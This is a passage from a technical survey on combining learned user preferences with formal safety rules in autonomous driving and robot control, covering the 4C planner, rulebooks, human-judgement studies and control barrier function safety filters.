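In 2024, Karagulle, Valdez Calderon and Ozay connected the learned weights to a planner in a system they call 4C, for "custom-and-correct-by-construction controller synthesis". In its test scenario, a car approaches a junction while a pedestrian crosses. The formula requires the car to stay at least 2 m from the pedestrian, reach a goal region, and respect the loose limits on acceleration and jerk from the previous section.

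The formula leaves out most of what makes driving look normal, such as the car's position in its lane. A planner that maximises the score can do anything with the quantities the formula omits. An expert could write more rules, but would probably overlook some. 4C instead takes the missing habits from a drive the user has recorded.

It first asks the user pairwise questions and selects the most probable of 1,000 candidate weight valuations. Under those weights, it picks the user's highest-scoring recorded drive. Then it solves this problem:

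minimise (difference from the recorded drive) − λ × (score)

subject to: the car model holds at every step, and the score is above zero

The difference is the sum of the gaps in forward position, sideways position, speed and heading over all time steps, weighted by 0.2, 0.4, 0.05 and 0.5 respectively. The number λ sets how much the learned preferences matter relative to staying close to the recording.

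Compliance now comes from the constraint rather than from maximising the score, so the plan obeys the rules even when λ is 0 and the preferences have no influence. The constraint also allows the same trajectories for every user. If no trajectory scores above zero, the solver reports that the problem has no solution, whereas a pure maximiser would have returned an illegal plan.

The solver handles a mixed-integer linear program, as in the optimal learning method. Learning used known trajectories to find the weights. Here the weights are fixed and the trajectory is unknown, so multiplying the weights by the unknown margins keeps the program linear without logarithms.

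The car model also has to be linear, although a car's dynamics are nonlinear. 4C starts from the bicycle model, which merges each pair of wheels into one, and approximates it with linear equations around the state in which the recorded drive began. It plans the whole manoeuvre at the start, over the full length of the recording, and does not replan.

### What the planned trajectories looked like

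The first tests used the driving simulator CARLA and three weight valuations. In the first valuation, all weights were 1. The second came from a simulated user who answered questions according to hidden weights, and the third from a simulated user who always gave the opposite answers.

With a recorded drive that obeyed the rules and λ at 0, all three plans were the same, as they should be. With λ at 100 and 1,000, they moved away from the recording. The recorded car ended short of the pedestrian, but the plan for the contrary user went through the crossing before the pedestrian got there. This formula allows both waiting and going first, but going first looks more fragile outside a simulation because it relies on the pedestrian not arriving early.

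The researchers also removed the recording and let the planner maximise the score alone. The cars then slowed down or steered towards the edge of the lane to get as far from the pedestrian as possible. They obeyed every rule, but few people drive like that. Whenever the distance margin determines the score, another half-metre raises it, and the formula sets no upper limit on that distance.

In a further test, the recorded drive broke the 2 m rule. With λ at 1,000, the plans for all three valuations still satisfied it. The test used only one such recording, but the constraint already guarantees this result within the model, so the test mostly confirms that the software works.

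### Four people in the simulator

In the pilot study, four participants drove with a steering wheel and pedals in front of a wide monitor. They recorded several drives and could discard any they disliked. Then they watched pairs of videos, imagining themselves as passengers, and answered up to 20 questions. 4C planned two trajectories for each person, one with λ = 100 and one with λ = 1. A tracking controller replayed both in CARLA, and the participants compared them without knowing which was which.

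Three of the four participants preferred the λ = 100 trajectory, which gave more weight to their learned preferences, and found the other one unnatural. But three of the four also preferred their own recorded drive to the λ = 100 trajectory because the recording seemed smoother.

If four people chose by tossing coins, at least three would pick a given option 31% of the time, and the researchers say that the study supports no broad conclusions. The two results also do not fit together well. According to the formula, the plan with λ at 1 should stay closer to the person's own recording. Most participants liked their own recording best, yet most found that plan unnatural.

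The replay may explain this result. The simulated car couldn't quite follow a path planned with simplified equations, and the tracking controller's corrections made the ride jerkier. The recordings came from CARLA's own cars, so they replayed smoothly. The comparison tested the plan and the tracking together, so it can't show whether people would have preferred their own driving to a well-executed plan.

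### The guarantee ends with the plan

The same mismatch limits the safety guarantee. 4C proves that the planned trajectory obeys the formula in the linear model. The proof doesn't extend to the car that the tracking controller steers through CARLA, let alone to a car on a road.

The linearised model can differ greatly from the real car. In one worked example, the researchers linearise around a car moving straight ahead at 0.5 m/s. In the resulting equations, a heading of 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) moves the car sideways at 5 cm per second, whatever its speed. At 5 m/s, the car would actually move sideways at about 50 cm per second. After two seconds, the model's sideways position would be off by 0.9 m, a large error when the rule is 2 m.

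A standard remedy is to plan with stricter rules. If engineers can show that the car is never more than 0.3 m from its planned position, they can make the plan stay 2.3 m from the pedestrian, and the real car will stay at least the required 2 m away. Increasing the minimum distance in the plan is safer than requiring a higher score, because the user's weights change how many metres a point of score corresponds to.

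Stricter rules are harder to satisfy. With the pedestrian 6 m ahead, the hardest braking leaves 2.4 m, so the car can still meet a requirement of 2.3 m. If the tracking error could reach 0.5 m, the requirement would rise to 2.5 m and the planner would find no valid plan, even though a perfectly controlled car could obey the original rule. The 4C researchers raise the mismatch problem and cite existing methods for it, but their planner requires only a score above zero.

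The later robot experiment by Karagulle and colleagues avoids this issue because its simulated robot has only a position and a velocity and accelerates as commanded, so its motion is linear and the planner's model is exact. The experiment cleanly tests whether learned weights change the route, but it doesn't test whether a physical robot would stay out of the forbidden square.

### When risk is one of the preferences

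A controller can also be provably correct and still take risks that a safety rule would forbid, if its specification allows risk to be traded against other objectives. Chen, Boggess and colleagues, in *Multi-Objective Controller Synthesis with Uncertain Human Preferences*, give the example of a rescue robot whose objectives are to take a short route to a victim and to pass through as few fire zones as possible. Their model is a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to the next state with known probabilities. A move along a road succeeds 90% of the time and otherwise leaves the robot where it was.

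The user's preference is a pair of weights that sum to one. People find such numbers hard to give, and different ways of asking yield different answers, so Chen and colleagues work with a range for each weight. In the example, the weight on distance can be anything from 0.2 to 0.5. Two routes are optimal somewhere in that range:

| Route | Expected distance (road blocks) | Expected fire zones |
|---|---|---|
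| Shorter | 6.66 | 1.12 |
| Longer | 8.89 | 0 |

The two routes tie when the distance weight is about 0.33. Above that, the best route goes through the fire. A slightly stronger preference for speed can therefore send the robot into a fire zone, even when every calculation is correct.

Chen and colleagues also call their controllers "sound", but in a different sense. For each state, their software produces as large a set of allowed actions as possible. The controller is sound if any way of choosing among those actions keeps each expected total within the bounds set by the user's range of weights, in this case 6.66 to 8.89 blocks and 0 to 1.12 fire zones. The bounds apply to averages over many runs, so a single run can be worse. A designer who wants fire zones to be off limits could delete the actions that enter them before optimising, provided a route remains.

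If fire spreads and blocks a road, a robot with several permitted actions can take another one without a new computation, which a robot following a single planned trajectory cannot do. Finding the largest set of permitted actions can be slow, and the size of the model is a poor predictor of how long it takes. The computation took at most 44 seconds for a drone model with 113,901 states, but produced no answer within an hour for a model of cooperating agents with 12,475 states.

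In an online study with 100 people, participants chose a plan based on their stated preferences over an arbitrary one 63% of the time. That is better than chance, but an arbitrary plan is a weak baseline. When participants compared a plan with several permitted routes to one with a single route, they found the flexible plan more informative 71% of the time and more satisfying 56% of the time, but they did not significantly favour it overall.

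### Planning against surroundings that move

4C needs the pedestrian's path in advance, but reactive synthesis does not. It computes a strategy, a rule for choosing the next action from what has happened so far, and the strategy must succeed whatever the surroundings do. In *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints*, Watanabe, Renninger and colleagues (2025) combine reactive synthesis with learning both the task itself and the preferences.

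The learned task is an automaton, a diagram of states in which each observation moves the robot along an arrow to the next state. A run completes the task if it ends in an accepting state. Each arrow has a probability based on how often the demonstrators took it, and the researchers treat more probable runs as preferred. An expert still has to write the safety rules, which stay fixed.

The learning algorithm arranges the demonstrations as a tree and merges similar states until the automaton is small. Merging lets the automaton accept runs that nobody demonstrated, which is useful but dangerous. In one test, a robot had to reach a charging station, but if it had been in water, it first had to dry off on a carpet. With five demonstrations and aggressive merging, the algorithm learned only "reach the charging station".

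Watanabe and colleagues compare two ways of preventing this. The first learns without the safety rule, then deletes every run that the rule forbids and rescales the remaining probabilities. The result is always safe, but the rescaling distorts the preferences. The second keeps track of the rule during learning and merges two states only if they are at the same stage of the rule, so a state in which the robot is wet never merges with one in which it is dry. In the charging test, the average error in the probabilities was about 22 times smaller with the second method. The second method is proven safe only if no demonstration breaks the rule, whereas the first is safe even if some do. A designer can meet this condition by discarding any demonstration that breaks the rule, much as with unsafe answers to pairwise questions.

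The rule doesn't ensure that the learned task is what the demonstrator meant. In every demonstration that used the carpet, the robot happened to reach the charger one step later. With milder merging, the algorithm made that a requirement.

For planning, the researchers model the robot and its surroundings as two players who take turns. Realizability in the earlier sense required only one trajectory that works, but here the robot needs a strategy that completes the task safely against every sequence of moves open to the other player. If there is no such strategy, the calculated cost stays infinite, so the designer can tell before the robot sets off.

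When winning strategies exist, the algorithm lists the best trade-offs between the robot's effort and the demonstrator's preferences, with worst-case limits on both. In one grid world, the robot represents a car and the other player represents a pedestrian who can walk only in the top two rows. One strategy follows the demonstrated style closely but can require an effort of up to 47, while another requires at most 12 but departs further from the style. Watanabe and colleagues also simulated 1,000 games against random opponents in a different grid world, where the robot had to find a shipwreck and catch a moving school of fish. The robot completed the task and stayed within its limits every time. Random opponents are a weak test, and the guarantee against hostile ones comes from the proof.

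The proof applies to a simplified world of discrete positions and alternating turns, so it has its own version of the mismatch in 4C. Calculating the trade-offs also took between 3.5 and 27 minutes in four small scenarios, which is acceptable for a robot in a known workspace but far too slow for a car reacting to someone at the kerb.

The controller is guaranteed to obey the rules only if its surroundings behave in ways the model allows. In the most realistic test, a robot arm mixed a cocktail from three bottles while a person beside it could borrow them. The model assumed that the person never reached for anything while the arm was holding a bottle, never borrowed the same bottle twice, and returned each one within two of the robot's actions. If the person keeps a bottle for longer, the guarantee no longer applies.

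## When the safety rules are incomplete or conflict

Even a sound score is limited by its formula. The formula may omit a rule or include one that is wrong for the situation, such as a ban on crossing a solid line when a stopped lorry blocks the lane. The rules may also conflict, so that no trajectory can meet them all.

The planner's score does not show that a safety rule is missing. Suppose the car has to pass between a pedestrian on its right and a cyclist on its left, and nobody has written a rule about cyclists. Moving left increases the car's distance margin from the pedestrian, so a planner that maximises the score may steer towards the cyclist, and the score can rise as the danger grows. Checking the weights or the solver cannot reveal the omission, because both use the same incomplete formula. Someone has to compare the car's behaviour with an independent judgement of how it should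 have driven.

The stopped lorry is harder to classify. If the rules only require the car to keep its distance and stay in its lane, waiting behind the lorry for an hour satisfies them all. The specification is realizable, but the planner can return a plan that is legal and useless. If the rules also require the car to reach the far side within 30 seconds, no trajectory satisfies them all, so the rules conflict.

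The designer can write an exception into the formula, such as requiring the car to stay in its lane unless the lane is blocked and the oncoming lane is clear. Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, excuse the car from their rule on following distance for two seconds after another vehicle cuts in. But they say that listing every conflict in advance is cumbersome and often intractable. Each exception also adds a condition that the sensors must detect correctly. A car that mistook a queue at a red light for broken-down vehicles would pull out to overtake it.

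### When the user's taste decides which rule to break

Suppose that in the running example a pedestrian steps into the road, leaving the car two options. In option D (unrelated to the earlier trajectory D), it brakes and passes 1 m from the pedestrian at no more than 6 m/s. In option E, it accelerates to 10 m/s and passes while the pedestrian is still 3 m away. Under the example's two rules, D has margins of −1 for distance and 2 for speed, and E has margins of 1 for distance and −2 for speed.

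| Weights (distance, speed) | Score of D | Score of E | What the car does |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 5) | min(−1, 10) = −1 | min(1, −10) = −10 | D: passes too close |
| (5, 1) | min(−5, 2) = −5 | min(5, −2) = −2 | E: breaks the speed limit |

The score is sound in both rows because it marks D and E as violations. But a controller that maximises the score still picks whichever has the less negative score, so the user's preferences determine which safety rule the car breaks. This is an inference from the definition of the weighted score, not an experimental result.

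The car may not even follow the user's taste. Weights of (5, 1) fitted someone who preferred A to B, accepting a closer pass in return for a lower speed. In the conflict, the same weights make the car speed up to keep its distance, because the effect of a large weight reverses once a rule is broken. With the alternative weighting by Mehdipour and colleagues, everyone who prefers A to B gets D, the slower option. That matches their taste better, but the outcome still depends on their taste.

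One answer also doesn't settle the choice between D and E. D wins whenever the distance weight is less than twice the speed weight, which is true for half of the weights between 0 and 1 that rank A above B. E wins for the other half. In their simulator study, Karagulle and colleagues asked only about trajectories that obey the rules, so no answer directly addressed a choice between violations. In a conflict, the outcome could depend on which candidate weights the software happened to draw.

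Putting comfort limits in the same formula as safety rules can make the car choose a less safe action. The pedestrian formula in that study limits jerk to 30 m/s³. Suppose an emergency stop would reach 45 m/s³ but keep the car far enough from the pedestrian, while gentler braking would bring it 1 m too close. With every weight at 1, the emergency stop scores −15 and the gentler braking scores −1, so the car chooses the gentler braking.

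A controller that accepts only positive scores, like 4C, returns no plan instead of choosing between D and E. But a moving car still has to do something. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) therefore don't treat any problem as infeasible. They argue that the car has to pick the least bad outcome even if every outcome is bad.

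### A fixed order of priority

Censi and colleagues developed rulebooks at the self-driving company nuTonomy. A rulebook is a set of rules with a priority order. Each rule measures how badly a trajectory violates it, with zero meaning full compliance. One trajectory is at least as good as another if, for every rule it violates more, there is a higher-priority rule that it violates less.

D violates the distance rule by 1 and the speed rule by 0, while E violates them by 0 and 2. E is better for every user if distance has priority, and D is better for every user if speed does. The designer can also leave the two rules unranked, in which case neither option is better and the planner may choose either. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) describes ordinary weighted scoring as the special case in which all rules have equal rank, which is why the weights could decide between D and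 E.

Choosing the order is still difficult. A car at 10 m/s has almost three times the kinetic energy of the same car at 6 m/s, so an expert could reasonably argue for D. But with a rulebook, someone makes that choice in advance and for everyone, and others can read it and object.

Censi and colleagues prove that adding a rule below all the others in a rulebook never reverses a strict ranking that the rulebook already makes. A designer could therefore add the user's preferences as the lowest-priority rule, using the learned score to define its violation as exp(−score). The learned score would then determine the whole ranking among trajectories that break no other rule, but it would have no influence between D and E.

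For a case where a broken-down vehicle blocks the lane, Halder and colleagues rank the rules in strict order, with avoiding collisions first, making progress second and staying in lane third. They sort violations into a few grades, with 0 for compliance. The planner can then combine the grades into one number by giving each rule its own block of binary digits. For the grades below, this means multiplying the progress grade by 4 and the collision grade by 32.

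| Trajectory | Collision (0–1) | Lack of progress (0–6) | Leaving the lane (0–3) | Combined cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes and returns to its lane | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Passes but does not return | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Stays in lane, makes little progress | 0 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| Collides | 1 | 4 | 0 | 48 |

The car incurs the lowest cost when it crosses the line, passes the obstacle and returns. No combination of lower-priority violations can outweigh a collision, because the lower grades add up to at most 27.

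Grading also keeps tiny differences in a higher rule from deciding the planner's choice. Under a strict order on exact values, a difference of 0.001 in the top rule overrides any difference in the rules below it. For the same reason, a single number cannot in general represent a strict order on continuous quantities, whatever weights the designer picks. However, a planner that uses grades may ignore real differences within a grade.

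Halder and colleagues tested the planner with twelve rules on 1,750 simulated traffic scenes, and it took 0.38 seconds on average. The usual method, which optimises one rule after another, took 4.9 seconds and failed to find a plan in 51.3% of the scenes. However, 0.38 seconds is still longer than the planner's 0.2-second steps, so a car that replanned at every step would need faster software or hardware.

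A priority order can also produce behaviour that its designers don't want. The planner in *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2021) first searches for a trajectory that obeys every rule. If there isn't one, it relaxes rules from the lowest priority upwards until a trajectory exists. In one simulated scene, a parked vehicle is in the way and someone has just got out of it. The minimum speed limit has the lowest priority, so the planner relaxes it first, and the car stops behind the parked vehicle.

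Xiao and colleagues rank lane keeping above minimum speed, so waiting behind the obstacle is an acceptable solution by their order. They thought it might not be desirable, so they relaxed lane keeping as well, and the car drove round. Halder and colleagues rank progress above lane keeping, and that one difference determines whether a car waits behind an obstacle or goes round it.

### Fixed weights and fallback manoeuvres

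A designer who wants to keep the weighted score can use the learned weights for trajectories that obey the rules and fixed weights, chosen by experts, for those that break the rules and so score below zero. The result is still sound because the weights don't affect the sign of the score, and the software makes the same choice between D and E for every user.

The units can also change which option wins. With both fixed weights at 1, D wins if the software measures distance in metres, but E wins if it uses centimetres.

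Fixing only the weights on safety rules, and leaving comfort weights to the user, still lets a comfort setting determine whether the car obeys a safety rule. In the jerk example, lowering the comfort weight from 1 to 0.05 changes the score of the emergency stop from −15 to −0.75, and the car then makes the stop and keeps its distance.

A third remedy is a manoeuvre that engineers design in advance for when planning fails. In the framework that Halder and colleagues describe, an ordinary planner first looks for a trajectory that meets every rule. If it finds none and attempts to repair its plan fail, the minimum-violation planner proposes a trajectory that deliberately breaks a rule. A safety operator or an automatic check should approve this trajectory. Without approval, the car carries out a fail-safe manoeuvre that at least avoids a collision.

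Engineers can test a fixed manoeuvre far more thoroughly than they can test everything a planner might produce, but they still have to decide when to use it. For example, braking to a halt is a sensible default on a quiet street but a bad one on a railway crossing.

### Testing an order against people's judgement

In *The Reasonable Crowd*, Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021) tested whether an expert's rule order agrees with what ordinary drivers find reasonable. They created 576 simulated drives through 92 traffic scenes. Sixty-five people, all with more than 20,000 miles of driving experience in North America, watched videos of two drives through the same scene and picked the more reasonable one. They gave 40,560 answers on 1,682 pairs.

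The researchers combined the answers into a majority verdict for each pair and compared these verdicts with several models, all of which used the same fourteen rules. One model was a rulebook that experts had written without seeing the data, and the others learned from the answers.

| Model | Agreement with the majority verdict |
|---|---|
| Rulebook, on pairs it could rank | 78.9% |
| Logistic regression (a weighted sum of violations) | 79.1% |
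| Random forest (many decision trees voting) | 82.3% |
| Median human participant | 84.1% |

The rulebook performed nearly as well as the learned models, and it did better in one important scene, where the choice was between hitting a pedestrian and hitting a vehicle. The rulebook chose to hit the vehicle, as did 29 of 34 people, but the logistic regression and the random forest both chose to hit the pedestrian. About 14% of the training pairs involved a collision, but nothing forced the models to put pedestrians' safety first.

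In another pair, one car passed far too close to a vehicle on its right, while the other broke a higher-priority rule by straying slightly onto the wrong side of the road. All fourteen people preferred the second car, which counts against a strict order of rules. Helou and colleagues suggest ignoring violations of a higher rule that fall below a threshold learned from data. The grades used by Halder and colleagues could do something similar if the lowest grade included small violations as well as perfect compliance.

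The answers also exposed gaps in the rules. The experts had written no rules about giving way to pedestrians on a crosswalk or about comfort. One rule also seemed too strict. It favoured changing lanes to stay clear of pedestrians who were not on the road, but all fourteen people who saw the two options preferred the car that kept going.

Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026), in *ScenicRules*, used the same answers to test a new rulebook of nineteen rules sorted into groups, which matched the majority's choice on 80.9% of pairs. Fitting a separate order to each scene, with safety always ranked first, raised agreement to between 85% and 86%. The fitted orders appear to have been scored on the answers used to fit them, so the gain on new scenes may be smaller.

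In one scene, pedestrians walked up close to the car. The default ordering favoured swerving away, but most people wanted the car to hold its course, perhaps because the pedestrians had caused the problem. A single ordering for all situations would get either this scene or others wrong.

Chang and colleagues attribute much of the remaining disagreement to differences between people, but those differences can't explain all of it. Helou and colleagues added a small decision tree to their rulebook for pairs the rulebook could not rank. Among pairs on which more than 90% of participants agreed, this combination still contradicted the majority about 13% of the time.

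The study is also a limited test of safety. The videos did not always show clearly whether a collision had happened, and the scenes contained no bicycles, traffic lights or stop signs. People judged what looked reasonable, which may differ from what prevents injuries.

### Who writes the rules

Karagulle and colleagues take the formula as given. In practice, an expert usually writes it, and small changes in wording affect the results. Chang and colleagues changed their rule about the correct side of the road so that it checked only the centre of the car instead of its whole outline. This reversed 69 of the rulebook's preferences and lowered its agreement with people from 81.0% to 79.0%.

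Censi and colleagues would ideally have national regulations set the priorities after public debate. One of their examples shows why a manufacturer might be the wrong choice to set them. A car can either hit an obstacle in its own lane or swerve into an oncoming vehicle. They put avoiding collisions for which the car would be at fault ahead of avoiding those that others cause, so the car hits the obstacle. A manufacturer has an interest in limiting its liability, and the order that does so will not always be the one that limits harm.

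Language models could draft formulas from plain text. Chang and colleagues use Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash for a related job, turning summaries of real collision reports into code for simulated test scenes. Each scene takes about 30 seconds and typically needs only minor human corrections. Those corrections would matter more for safety rules. An error in a test scene may waste a test, but if a rule is wrong, the soundness proof guarantees that the controller obeys the wrong formula.

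Plain language is often ambiguous in ways that a formula cannot be. Take the instruction "slow to 3 m/s when a pedestrian is within 10 m". There are at least two translations:

- At every moment, if a pedestrian is within 10 m, the speed is at most 3 m/s.
- At every moment, if a pedestrian is within 10 m, the speed drops to 3 m/s or less at some point in the next two seconds.

Suppose a pedestrian appears from behind a van, 8 m ahead of a car travelling at 8 m/s. The car immediately violates the first version of the rule, whatever it does. If it brakes at 5 m/s², it slows to 3 m/s after 1 s and satisfies the second version. Both versions are valid STL, so a grammar check would accept either.

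A better check is to find a trajectory on which the two versions disagree and ask an expert whether it should be legal. This works whether a person or a language model wrote the formulas, but it cannot expose a mistake that all of them share, such as a missing rule about cyclists.

### Can strict rules make driving worse?

*Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) found that road users in a large Waymo dataset often deviated from two traffic rules, on safe following distance and speed limits. Most of the large violations concerned distance. The paper concludes that automated vehicles need knowledge of actual human behaviour, as well as fixed traffic rules, to drive more flexibly and more like humans.

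Critics can go further and argue that a car that obeys every rule is a hazard, because it may brake unexpectedly or wait behind a lorry and block the road, and because passengers who find it tiresome will switch it off. Some participants preferred a steady course to a swerve around nearby pedestrians, which gives this argument some support.

Breaking a rule isn't necessarily safe just because drivers often do it, though. Many people follow too closely and never crash, but a longer gap protects them on the rare occasion when the car in front stops suddenly. Regulators may also refuse to accept a common habit, as they did with Tesla's rolling stops, which led to a recall.

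The stronger part of the objection concerns badly written rules. Chang and colleagues describe two real cars that left their lane. A Waymo car swerved into the next lane to avoid a scooter rider who had fallen in front of it, and a Tesla entered the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle. An absolute ban on leaving the lane would have forbidden both manoeuvres. A rulebook that ranks collisions above lane keeping, and lane keeping above comfort, allows swerving around the rider but forbids swerving around the puddle.

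Rules can therefore be flexible without being controlled by each user's learned weights. But a priority order can only settle conflicts between rules that someone has already written, so it doesn't help in a situation that no traffic law mentions, even though a human driver can respond sensibly to one.

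## Safety enforced by constraints and filters outside the objective

A designer who has written down the safety rules does not have to build them into the score. A separate part of the controller can forbid unsafe actions, which leaves the learned score free to be a weighted sum, a neural network or anything else. This is a serious objection to sound objectives. In the earlier example, a weighted minimum could favour the faster drive only after the designer added a time limit, whereas a score that doesn't have to be sound can reward speed directly.

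The most direct way to forbid something is a hard constraint, a condition that every plan must meet before the planner compares scores. In the running example, a weighted sum with weights of (1, 5) ranked the unsafe trajectory C first. Discarding every trajectory with a negative margin before comparing scores removes C and leaves A ranked first. Changing the weights to (1, 50) raises C's score, but C stays excluded. Unlike a penalty, a hard constraint has no size that the designer could set too low. 4C also imposes a hard constraint by requiring every plan to score above zero, although this constraint reuses the learned score.

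### Safety filters and control barrier functions

A safety filter applies the same idea to one control input at a time. Another controller, which may follow a learned preference, proposes each input. If the input violates a safety condition, the filter changes it as little as possible to satisfy the condition.

The condition has to take effect early. A car that is 2.1 m from a pedestrian and still moving fast obeys the distance rule, but nothing it does next can prevent a violation. A control barrier function (CBF) deals with this by limiting how quickly the car may use up its margin. It is a function h of the system's state that is zero or positive in the safe set and negative outside it. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, use conditions of this kind:

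rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

- h is the remaining margin, for example the distance to the pedestrian minus 2 m.
- The rate of change of h is negative while the car approaches. It depends on the control input, which is how the condition restricts what the controller may do.
- α is a positive number that the designer chooses. It sets what share of the remaining margin the system may use up per second.

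If a small robot can set its speed directly and drives straight at someone standing still, the rate of change of h is minus its speed, so with α = 1 the condition becomes "speed ≤ h". The robot may drive at 8 m/s from 10 m away, at 4 m/s from 6 m and at 0.5 m/s from 2.5 m. If its preferred speed is 5 m/s, the filter does nothing until the robot is 7 m away and then slows it gradually. h can shrink towards zero but never becomes negative. Ames and colleagues explain that some earlier conditions never allowed h to fall. Such a condition would stop the robot from approaching a person even from 100 m away.

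In many vehicle models, the rate of change of h splits into a part that the input doesn't affect and a part proportional to the input. The barrier condition is then a linear limit on the input, and the filter solves a small optimisation problem:

minimise (input − proposed input)²

subject to: (change in h without input) + (effect of input on h) × input ≥ −α × h

This is a quadratic program, a type of problem that computers solve quickly. Ames and colleagues cite robots that solve similar programs 200 to 1,000 times a second.

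A car is harder to handle because its controller sets acceleration rather than speed. Acceleration has no immediate effect on the distance to the pedestrian, so "distance − 2" gives the filter nothing to limit. One solution is to subtract the braking distance as well. For a car that can brake at 5 m/s²:

h = distance − 2 − speed² / (2 × 5)

When the car is moving at 6 m/s and is 10 m from the pedestrian, h is 10 − 2 − 3.6 = 4.4. With α = 1, the condition requires the car to brake at 1.33 m/s² or harder. With α = 2, the car may still accelerate. Both values are safe if the model is exact, because full braking always stops h from falling. α therefore determines how late the car brakes, which is partly a matter of taste.

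In this example, the formula includes the braking limit. Ames and colleagues give a general construction for systems whose inputs act with this kind of delay, but they warn that it may fail when the inputs are limited, as they are in every real car. In 2016 they called the design of barrier functions for such cases an open question.

### What a filter does to the behaviour it corrects

A filter guarantees safety in the model, but the controller and filter together can still behave poorly. Suppose the robot's goal lies directly behind the pedestrian and its controller always proposes driving straight ahead. The filter removes the forward motion but adds no sideways motion, so the robot stops in front of the pedestrian and stays there. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (Chen, Mestres and colleagues, 2026) lists such unwanted resting points among the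 side effects of filtering, along with endless loops and unbounded trajectories. It proposes tuning the controller and filter together to remedy them. A planner that considered the whole route under a hard constraint could also find the way round.

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that filtering need not reduce performance in the long run. They study reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to earn a reward. They define a perfect filter as one that replaces an action only if that action could take the system out of the largest set of states from which the system can stay safe forever. Such a filter passes every safe action and replaces every unsafe one with a safe one. It therefore allows exactly the safe behaviours, so software that learns the best behaviour available through the filter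 has found the best safe behaviour overall.

The proof assumes a perfect filter, a safe starting state and unchanging dynamics. Standard methods for computing such a filter become impractical beyond six state variables, so Oh and colleagues tested two approximations on a simulated car. The first filter simulated each proposed action and checked whether the car could still stop safely afterwards. It allowed no violations in either of two tasks, and the car earned at least as much reward as without a filter. The second used a neural network to estimate what was safe, and it allowed some violations.

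The learned behaviour may depend on the filter, though. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, trained software to steer a simulated robot past obstacles and tested it in 1,000 random environments. Software trained with a filter reached the goal in 98.8% of them with the filter on, but only 38.7% with it off. Software that had never had a filter did better than that, at 51.4%, probably because it had experienced the results of its mistakes. Adding a reward for proposing safe actions to the training with a filter raised success with the filter off to 92.7%. A designer who puts no limits on the learned score therefore has to make sure the filter is always running.

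### Letting a person tune the filter

Cosner, Tucker and colleagues (2021), in *Safety-Aware Preference-Based Learning for Safety-Critical Control*, used a person's preferences to set the filter itself. Their four-legged robot had to walk between obstacles to a goal. A simple controller proposed a walking speed and turning rate towards the goal, and a barrier-based filter corrected them. The filter's condition had four adjustable numbers:

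(modelled rate of change of h) − φ × (effect of input on h)² − a − b × (size of input) ≥ −α × h

- α has the same role as before.
- φ (phi) protects against disturbances, meaning differences between the commanded velocity and the robot's actual movement.
- a protects against errors in the measured positions of obstacles.
- b protects against the same errors but adds more caution the faster the robot moves.

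Cosner and colleagues proved that if the position errors are bounded, large enough values of a and b compensate for them. They estimated these values from worst-case assumptions and tested them in simulation. The robot stayed safe but failed to advance towards the goal.

They then let a person choose by comparing the three settings the robot tried in each round and labelling each one safe or unsafe. From both the comparisons and the labels, the algorithm estimated a single utility for every setting, a number that works like the learned scores in earlier sections. A "safe" label counted as evidence that the utility was above a fixed threshold, and an "unsafe" label as evidence that it was below.

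The algorithm could not consider all of the roughly 13,000 possible combinations in every round, so it considered only those it had already tried and those near a random line through the best one so far. Among these, it tried only combinations whose estimated utility was more than half a standard deviation above the threshold. If its model was right, each had at least a 69% chance of being safe. In simulations with artificial utility functions, this rule reduced the number of unsafe combinations tried and hardly affected how close the algorithm came to the best one.

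The learning ran for 30 rounds in simulation, where the software placed every obstacle 10 cm from its true position. It continued for 7 rounds in a laboratory and 3 outdoors on grass, until the user was satisfied.

| Setting | α | φ | a | b | Permitted overshoot for a disturbance of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case estimate | 2 | 0.5 | 0.065 | 0.485 | 0.25 |
| Preferred after simulation | 3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.015 | 0.14 |
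| Preferred after indoor rounds | 4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Preferred after outdoor rounds | 5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.50 |

Using the learned settings, the robot passed between the obstacles with what Cosner and colleagues describe as only minor safety violations. The largest change from the worst-case estimate was in b, which fell from 0.485 to almost zero. The search could not have kept the worst-case value because it capped b at 0.05.

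The last column follows from another part of their theory, which says how far h can fall below zero when the robot doesn't move exactly as commanded:

permitted overshoot = disturbance² / (4 × φ × α)

The formula comes from two opposing effects. A disturbance can lower the rate of change of h by up to the disturbance times the effect of the input on h, while the φ term adds a margin of φ times the square of that effect. The disturbance's effect exceeds this margin by at most disturbance² / (4φ). When h is negative, the α term pushes it back up, and it offsets this excess once h has fallen to −disturbance² / (4φα). For the setting preferred after simulation, that is −1 / (4 × 0.6 × 3), or about −0.14. The barrier function is the robot's clearance in metres minus a term for its heading, so a value of −0.14 doesn't necessarily mean that the robot has touched an obstacle.

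In this method, preferences change how strong the guarantee is, whereas weights in a sound score can never change which trajectories count as safe. The user's final choice in the outdoor test raised the permitted overshoot to 0.50, and even that figure assumes that a and b are large enough to cover the errors in the obstacles' positions. The learned values of b are far below the worst-case estimate, so the theorem no longer clearly applies to them. Cosner and colleagues accept this because any positive values still give some protection, and because they regard an unsafe setting as undesirable rather than catastrophic. This makes sense for a slow robot on a test course. In a car near pedestrians, the owner's preferences would determine how much error the safety system can tolerate.

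*Learning Personalized Safety Interventions for Haptic Human-Robot Shared Control* (2026) applies the same idea to machines that a person steers through a device that pushes back. Users edit a replay of the forces they felt, and the software adjusts the filter to match. The adjusted filter came closer to the desired forces than the standard settings did, but a full user study is still to come.

### Never trying an unsafe setting

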